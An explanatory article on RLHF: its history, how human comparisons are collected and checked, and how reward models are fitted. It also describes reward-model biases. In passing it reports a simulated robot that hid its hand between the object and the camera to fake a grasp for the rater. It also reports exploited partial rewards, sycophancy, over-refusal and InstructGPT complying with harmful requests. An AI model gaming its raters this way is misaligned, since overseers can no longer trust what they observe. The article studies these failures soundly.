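# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: How It Works and Why Inconsistent, Slow Human Rating Makes It Brittle

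## What RLHF is and why it was invented

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down what it is. For a chatbot, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The chatbot is then trained further to give answers that the second model scores highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and video games. It became widely known in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

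### Training by imitation

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining goes through a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

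This produces a model that imitates documents very well but is not yet a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Llama is working as trained, since many web pages ramble like that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

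The obvious remedy is to have the model imitate better material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect a set of prompts (what users type), each with a good written answer, and train the model on them. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the data is different, and the model is trained to predict only the words of the answer, so that it learns to produce answers and not questions. Supervised fine-tuning works well for teaching the format of a conversation. When asked for the capital of France, a model that has only been pretrained may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if it were completing a quiz, whereas a fine-tuned model answers the question.

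Imitation works less well for teaching quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give several reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Word-by-word imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the human examples, including the poor ones. And when the model writes on its own, it continues from its own earlier words, which can lead it into text unlike the examples, where it performs worse. Lambert adds that imitation never shows a model what to avoid.

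### Easy to judge, hard to specify

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and is trained to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This requires a rule for calculating the reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a comparable rule for judging an answer to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, or even for judging a summary. Researchers did have automatic measures for summaries, chiefly ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a summary written by a person. However, Stiennon and colleagues cite earlier studies that criticised such measures for tracking human judgement poorly.

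Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the same problem for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. If the designers use a rough approximation, training will often find behaviour that satisfies the formula but is not what they intended. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem if the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a person's.

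People can watch two attempts at a task and say which is better. The standard illustration is a backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a simulated robot. The formula multiplied the robot's backward roll by a bonus for height, motor activity and backward sliding, each with a hand-picked weight. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one that learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and OpenAI judged the elegance of the results, so this is more a demonstration than a controlled test, but it does show how little human time the method can need.

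RLHF uses comparisons rather than marks out of ten because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

The remaining problem was cost, because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, too many to pay someone to watch. The solution, and the central idea of RLHF, is to have people judge a small sample and to train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements on everything else. During about an hour of human work on the backflip, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, guided throughout by predicted rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems in these experiments did.

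For a language model, the procedure usually starts after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The developer has the model write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters follow written instructions to judge which answer is better. The developer then fits a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to output a single score for an answer instead of text. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers a large set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable and penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. No person needs to read the answers in this stage. The developer can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the process.

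### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Lambert traces the idea to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored a program's actions one by one and the program learned a reward model from the scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to much harder tasks. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, taking three to five seconds over each choice. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on around 700 comparisons, without access to the true reward, performed nearly as well as one trained on that reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games but fell well short in others, and in Qbert it never got past the first level. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues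 estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

Problems appeared even at this scale. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, comparisons from a program that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. Often they worked only as well as a program-supplied set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that rater mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same game, and the uneven pace of ratings may have been responsible. In a separate test, the experimenters gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. OpenAI also describes a robot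 that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that the rater saw what looked like a grasp.

OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their summarising model mostly copied sentences from the source. It had learned the raters' idea of a good summary, which the researchers did not share. Stiennon and colleagues returned to the task in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of the raters, collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from having learned to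 write longer summaries. With length held equal, the preference for their summaries over the human ones fell by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred those from the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model roughly 65% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the same method from summarising to the range of tasks customers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, the reward model used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of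 the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

Raters' preference for the small model does not mean that it knew more than the large one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts the additional training at under 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The raters were also largely the same people whose preferences had shaped the model. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with raters who had supplied no training data, and these raters favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. The check does not show how well the model serves people unlike either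 group, or what it does on questions where people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. InstructGPT also continued to invent facts, hedge at length over simple questions and accept false premises.

By January 2022, OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default on its paid service for developers. This was the first time the company had put its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) into a product. ChatGPT followed ten months later, trained by the same methods with slight differences in how OpenAI collected the data.

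### RLHF in late 2026

In early 2023, interest in training language models after pretraining was largely focused on RLHF, which is now one part of what developers call post-training. Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (where RLHF dominates) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code against tests, so no rater is needed. No such check exists for tone, tact or whether a refusal was reasonable, so developers leave these to preference training.

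The openly documented recipes combine these methods. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, finished with a round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Many developers also use AI to supply some or all of the preferences. The mix of methods behind the leading models is not public. OpenAI attributes the better alignment of its GPT-6 Astra to changes running from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, and developers' statements are rarely more specific than that. According to Lambert, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training,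 but cheaper AI feedback has clearly not fully replaced human data, and much of the industry regards its human data as a substantial competitive advantage.

RLHF uses human comparisons in place of a formula, which creates two weaknesses. First, raters apply the same rules inconsistently. Given identical instructions and the same pair of answers to a question about medication doses, one rater may choose the refusal and another the direct reply. The reward model then has to fit both choices as evidence of what people want. Second, RLHF is slow to follow changes in the safety rules, the developer's written decisions on which requests the model should answer, decline or handle with care. If the rules used to prohibit answering dose questions but now permit it, the old comparisons still favour refusing, and a reward model fitted to them still gives refusals the higher score. The developer can't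 fix this by editing a line in the reward model, and usually has to collect new judgements from raters.

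## How human ratings are collected

Rating starts with prompts, and OpenAI had few suitable ones when it began work on InstructGPT, because people seldom typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had raters write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and some imitated uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's service. Once an early InstructGPT was running on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, its users supplied most of the prompts. They saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered personal information out of the training set. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, users wrote 26,584 and raters wrote 6,623. Nearly half of the users' prompts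 asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

The developer then has the model answer each prompt several times. The answers usually differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. InstructGPT's raters saw between four and nine answers per prompt. Most came from models with only supervised fine-tuning, and some from models partway through reinforcement learning. Ratings of answers from the model in training, or from a closely related model, are called on-policy data. Lambert considers them particularly important because each family of models has its own writing patterns. Repeated runs can also produce nearly identical answers, and a choice between those means little. Lambert, for example, was asked to choose between two ChatGPT answers that hardly differed in content.

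Raters worked on a web page. They first went through the answers one at a time, giving each a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, gave harmful advice, or denigrated a protected group. An earlier version also asked whether the answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text. Raters then ranked all the answers from best to worst, and could tie answers of similar quality. OpenAI asked them to skip a task if the request was very unclear or needed expertise they lacked.

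Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day, and the model produces four answers. A gives the limit printed on the packet. B is a refusal. C gives the limit and explains when to ask a pharmacist. D gives a limit ten times too high. A rater who ranks them C, A, B, D has made six comparisons: C beat A, B and D; A beat B and D; and B beat D. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers give 36. At six to 36 comparisons per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers removed the ties.

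The reward model receives each comparison as a prompt, two answers and a record of which one won. It does not receive the marks out of seven, the yes/no answers or the rater's reason. The comparison "B beat D" therefore favours a refusal, even if the rater thought the refusal was poor and merely safer than a dangerous overdose. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not the correct one, only the better of the two.

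Ranking saves a lot of reading, but one mistake can affect several comparisons. If the rater wrongly believes that the limit in A is an error and moves A to the bottom, two of the six comparisons flip. With nine answers, one misplaced answer can flip as many as eight comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that the comparisons within a task were so closely related that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

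### Scores, choices and graded scales

Rating formats differ in how much effort they require from the rater. The simplest is a score for a single answer, say from 1 to 5. A score can show that every answer to a prompt is bad, which a comparison between answers can't. But it relies on each rater applying the same standard to every answer, and on different raters meaning the same thing by a 4. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer are a score with only two values. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons. The public dataset UltraFeedback does this by pairing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

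A rater can choose the better of two answers without any outside standard, but the choice does not show how much better that answer was or whether either answer was acceptable.

Graded scales are meant to recover the size of the difference. On a five-point scale, 1 might mean that A is much better, 3 that the answers are tied and 5 that B is much better. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no middle and therefore no ties. Before training the reward model, though, Anthropic reduced each of these marks to a winner and a loser:

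| Rater's mark | Meaning | What the reward model is given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is far better | A beat B |
| 4 | A is barely better | A beat B |
| 5 | B is barely better | B beat A |
| 8 | B is far better | B beat A |

A change from 4 to 5, the smallest the scale allows, reverses the comparison, while the much larger change from 1 to 4 leaves it the same. Reducing marks to comparisons can also change a group's verdict. If two raters mark a pair 4 because A reads slightly better, and a third marks it 8 after noticing that A contains a dangerous dosing error, the average mark is 5.3, which favours B, but the comparisons favour A by two to one.

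According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, nearly everyone reduces graded preferences to a winner and a loser and keeps any ratings separately. One reason is that the standard formula for fitting a reward model needs only a winner and a loser. Another is that grades have the same problem as scores, since one person's "far better" is another's "slightly better". The reward model can still learn that a preference is strong if raters choose the same kind of answer almost every time. But it cannot learn this from one judgement of an unusual pair, and the strength of a preference matters most for rare but serious errors.

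Ties present a similar problem. With an eight-point scale, a rater who sees no difference still has to choose one answer, and the reward model receives that choice in the same form as a confident one. InstructGPT's raters could declare a tie, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs from training, so the reward model got no information about which answers were equally good.

### The InstructGPT raters and their instructions

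OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It kept the group small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full time. Candidates took a screening test in four parts:

- They flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
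- They ranked several answers to real customers' prompts, which the researchers again compared with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these from 1 to 7.
- They stated which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

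The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The final selection was subjective.

A test like this removes careless candidates, but it also favours people who judge answers as OpenAI's researchers do, so the contractors were not a representative sample of the public. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). All 19 agreed that the instructions made their task clear, although the contractors' judgements matched each other only about 73% of the time.

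OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project, most importantly the order of priorities. While raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more in most tasks. Ouyang and colleagues write that the later order reflects what they really cared about, but training on it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, which they left for later work. They expected the right amount of refusal to vary between applications, and they were wary of over-refusal, where a model declines requests it should answer.

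The two priority orders can give opposite results for the same pair of answers. If a user asks for a convincing scam email, a rater who puts helpfulness first should choose an answer that supplies it over a refusal, while one who puts harmlessness first should choose the refusal. The resulting comparison doesn't show which order the rater followed. InstructGPT's reward model learned from helpfulness-first judgements, and the finished model usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps its greatest limitation.

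Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, raters should still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine, law or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Small points in the rating instructions can shape the model. OpenAI asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. OpenAI published the full instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

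### Project Lily

OpenAI has since been less open about its raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and document the values in their models, found no comparable information for GPT-4 or later work. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media describes an OpenAI programme from leaked internal guides, Slack channels and real prompts, and from the account of a person who works with them.

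According to Cox, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The scale has seven points, according to *ChatGPT-Daten* (2026), the German IT company ctsd's summary of the reporting. Under one guide, answers should reflect the user's intent, help accurately and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to the documents, contractors also work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and less inclined to present itself as human.

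The written summary addresses a weakness of the InstructGPT set-up, in which raters judged answers to other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user meant. If raters first write down their interpretation, a reviewer can tell whether an odd rating came from misreading the request or from a different view of the answers. Having users rate the answers to their own questions would avoid the misreading, but people may favour answers that flatter them. Lambert mentions this as an open question and credits it to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers.

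Project Lily's contractors sometimes see information about the user in addition to the conversation. Cox reports that the dashboard hides usernames but may show a summary of ChatGPT's "memories" of the user, in some cases including where the person may live. This context can help a rater work out what the user wants, but it reduces the user's privacy. In some of the prompts, users asked ChatGPT not to share the contents. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

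A second report, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), appeared eight days later, based on further internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some review the others' work, partly to catch people who use AI to do it. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not use AI-detection software, which is unreliable according to the document. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

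All three contractors said the rules prohibit AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Another admitted to having used it and showed 404 Media what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors for AI training. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to extracts from 404 Media's story on Slashdot (2026).

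A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst answer. Cox does not link this person to Project Lily. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. Accounts from four anonymous workers can show that such things happen, but not how often.

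### Checking the raters' work

A developer can test raters before they start, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and then give them a trial period. Lambert writes that buyers expect to throw out a larger share of a data supplier's early batches while the two sides settle what they want. Raters continue to have questions after that, which InstructGPT's researchers answered in a shared chat room. Even so, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that several studies found a mismatch between what researchers intended and what raters did.

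Developers can catch carelessness during the work by mixing in items with known answers. Suppose each batch contains ten hidden test pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, and a rater must get at least eight right. Someone choosing at random passes about 5% of the time, and a rater who is right on 90% of such pairs passes about 93% of the time. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer fails every time, unless they recognise the test pairs. The method works best on pairs with an obvious answer, such as one with a factual error. If the question is whether a refusal was reasonable, the "known" answer is the developer's opinion, and a rater can fail by disagreeing with it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, describes a related check, in which developers keep only the raters who agree closely with experts.

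Hidden items are much less useful for catching a rater who pastes the task into a chatbot, since the chatbot may well answer them correctly. The developer then pays for a person's judgement but unknowingly gets a machine's. To catch this, a second person audits the rater's scores and written comments. The signs that OpenAI's reviewers look for would also fit an honest contractor who works quickly and uses dashes often, so these audits probably produce some false accusations.

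The most direct check is to have several people rate the same item. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller when they share a misunderstanding, and where they disagree about values there may be no right answer. Collecting three ratings per pair also means a third as many pairs for the same money. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of their comparisons, though they acknowledged that repeated labels could have helped show where contractors disagreed. No second rater then sees most of the pairs that a careless contractor gets wrong, but the reward model can still average out some of these errors if other raters have judged similar pairs carefully.

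## How ratings become a reward model

During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote about 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512. If a rater needed one minute per answer, scoring them all would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The model changes after every batch, so nobody can rate the next batch in advance, and training would have to pause after each one for more than eight hours of rating.

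A reward model scores answers without the wait for human raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for post-training, relies completely on one at this stage. Its developers took 75,815 prompts from a public dataset of comparisons, did not train on the comparisons, and had an existing reward model score every answer.

### A language model that outputs one number

At each token, a language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its output layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines what the model is likely to write next. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, a linear head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. The standard design, according to Lambert, applies the head to the hidden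 state at the end of the answer. The model reads from left to right, so it has processed the prompt and the whole answer only at that point.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the reward model's scoring head with random weights, so its first scores were meaningless. The rest of the model started with the parameters of the fine-tuned language model.

The reward model can be smaller than the model it helps train. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, including the 175-billion-parameter version. Larger reward models could fit the comparisons better, but their training was less stable and they took much more compute to run.

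### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons contain winners and losers but no scores, so the developer needs a formula that connects the two. The usual choice is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, it wins 75% of the time. A linear head can output any number, including a negative one, so reward models use a score r and set the strength to e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

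P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. That chance rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1 and 88% if A is ahead by 2. If B is ahead by 2, A's chance is 12%.

Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the comparisons, called the loss. For one comparison it is

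loss = −ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.13 if the winner is ahead by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the loser is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, points out that this is logistic regression, a long-established method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in score.

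### Fitting a 70-to-30 split

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the question about ibuprofen. A gives the dose, B only refers the user to a pharmacist, and 70 raters choose A. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

−0.7 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.3 ln sigmoid(−d)

The slope of this curve is sigmoid(d) − 0.7. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the predicted probability there equals the raters' 70%. This happens at d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

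Training widens the gap between the two scores in small steps. If both scores start at zero, the reward model predicts 50% and the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so widening the gap reduces the loss. With a step size of 1, one gradient step raises r(A) by 0.2 and lowers r(B) by 0.2, which makes the gap 0.4 and the prediction 60%. Each later step is smaller. The next two take the gap to 0.60 and then 0.71, and it eventually settles at 0.85. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61 but can't go lower, because no pair of scores can predict which raters will be in the minority.

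If all 100 raters had chosen A, a wider gap would always reduce the loss a little further. The same is true for most of InstructGPT's pairs, because only one contractor judged each of them. The reward model can learn something like a 70-to-30 split only from many similar pairs, where some raters chose the direct answer and others the referral, so that their effects on the shared parameters partly cancel out. If training goes through the comparisons too many times, the reward model starts to fit each individual judgement instead. Lambert writes that the most common practice is therefore to go through them only once, and OpenAI saw clear overfitting when it made more passes.

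Only differences in score between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to both r(A) and r(B) doesn't change the gap, the prediction or the loss. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the amount added could even differ from prompt to prompt, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1, and a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and OpenAI did the same with the answers that InstructGPT's raters had written.

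### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and that their choices depend only on the gap between two scores. Neither assumption is quite true of people. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation, which doesn't require human values to be a single number.

One way it can fail, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), is that preferences can run in a circle. Take three raters and three answers:

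| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, no set of scores can put each answer above the next. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a simple test for this problem, which is to add up the log-odds of the pairs around each cycle. Scores that reproduce the comparisons exactly exist only if every such sum is zero. Here each pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69, and the sum is 2.08.

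Raters can also differ without producing a circle. A 70-to-30 split might come from 100 people who all lean slightly towards the direct answer, or from 70 who always want one and 30 who never do. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons are not in general enough to identify the mixture of raters behind them, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's raters produced such rankings, but the loss splits them into pairs.

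The formula can also fit the ratings well when raters choose carelessly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that if inattentive raters habitually pick the more familiar format, the formula can represent that habit perfectly well as a score. The resulting scores can reverse the order that the same people would have chosen on reflection.

### Training on whole rankings

K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer is paired with K − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. If the pairs from nine answers are shuffled into the full dataset, training updates the reward model on the same answer up to eight separate times. This is much like going through the data eight times, which explains the overfitting that OpenAI saw.

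To avoid overfitting, OpenAI had the reward model score each answer to a prompt once, calculated the loss for every pair from those scores, and adjusted the model once using the average loss. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as one with four. This method takes less computation, since nine answers need only nine passes through the network. After the change, the reward model predicted new comparisons much more accurately.

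### From rated answers to new ones

In the worked example, training changed two scores directly. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so a training step that raises the score of a direct answer about ibuprofen can also change the scores of answers about paracetamol. Pretraining has already given the two kinds of text similar hidden states, so ratings on a few thousand prompts can influence the scores of millions of answers that nobody has rated.

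There is good evidence that reward models can predict human choices beyond their training data. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It matched the raters' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other (66.9%). It also scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped in 97.2% of cases, so its scores depended on more than vocabulary.

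Further gains in accuracy require many more comparisons or a much larger model. In the same experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for comparisons continued, a gain of five points would take more than 20 times as many. *WorldPM* (2025) tested reward models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that scale helped where answers contained factual errors or failed to address the question. It found no clear improvement from more data or a larger model on open-ended questions of taste.

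### Learning the wrong feature

A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the winning answer, whether or not that feature is why the rater preferred it. Suppose thorough answers usually beat thin ones and are usually longer. A reward model can then do fairly well by measuring length, which is much easier to detect than thoroughness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to the label, which leaves out the qualities that decided the choice, so the reward model has to rely on statistical patterns across similar examples.

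Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by having people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", can also raise a score, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

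Developers have tried to train these habits out, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model could not distinguish correct from wrong answers of similar length, but often picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes scored it below the shorter wrong answer.

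All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and wrong answers generally scored higher when stated without hedging. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding and removing the direction in the hidden state that corresponded to each, but this technique did not work well for sycophancy.

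RM-Bench, released in 2024, tests whether reward models can judge an answer's content separately from its presentation. In its hard pairs, the worse answer is more polished, so a reward model that judges by style will score below the 50% expected from guessing. In results collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the developer Skywork scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones. A later Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6% and 93.5%. This style bias is therefore largely avoidable, although avoiding it took a great deal of data.

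### How accurate reward models are

A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of new comparisons in which it gives the response the rater preferred a higher score. If the test uses individual people's choices, even an ideal reward model falls short of 100% because raters disagree. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, a model that always chose the majority's answer would be right 70% of the time. The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy of 72.4% is close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other, so it doesn't indicate a poor fit.

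In recent tests, reward models varied widely in how accurately they predicted real users' votes. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on between 120 and 376 votes in each of four areas, excluding ties. A public model predicted the winner in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematical ones, while a proprietary model was right in 74% and 88%, respectively.

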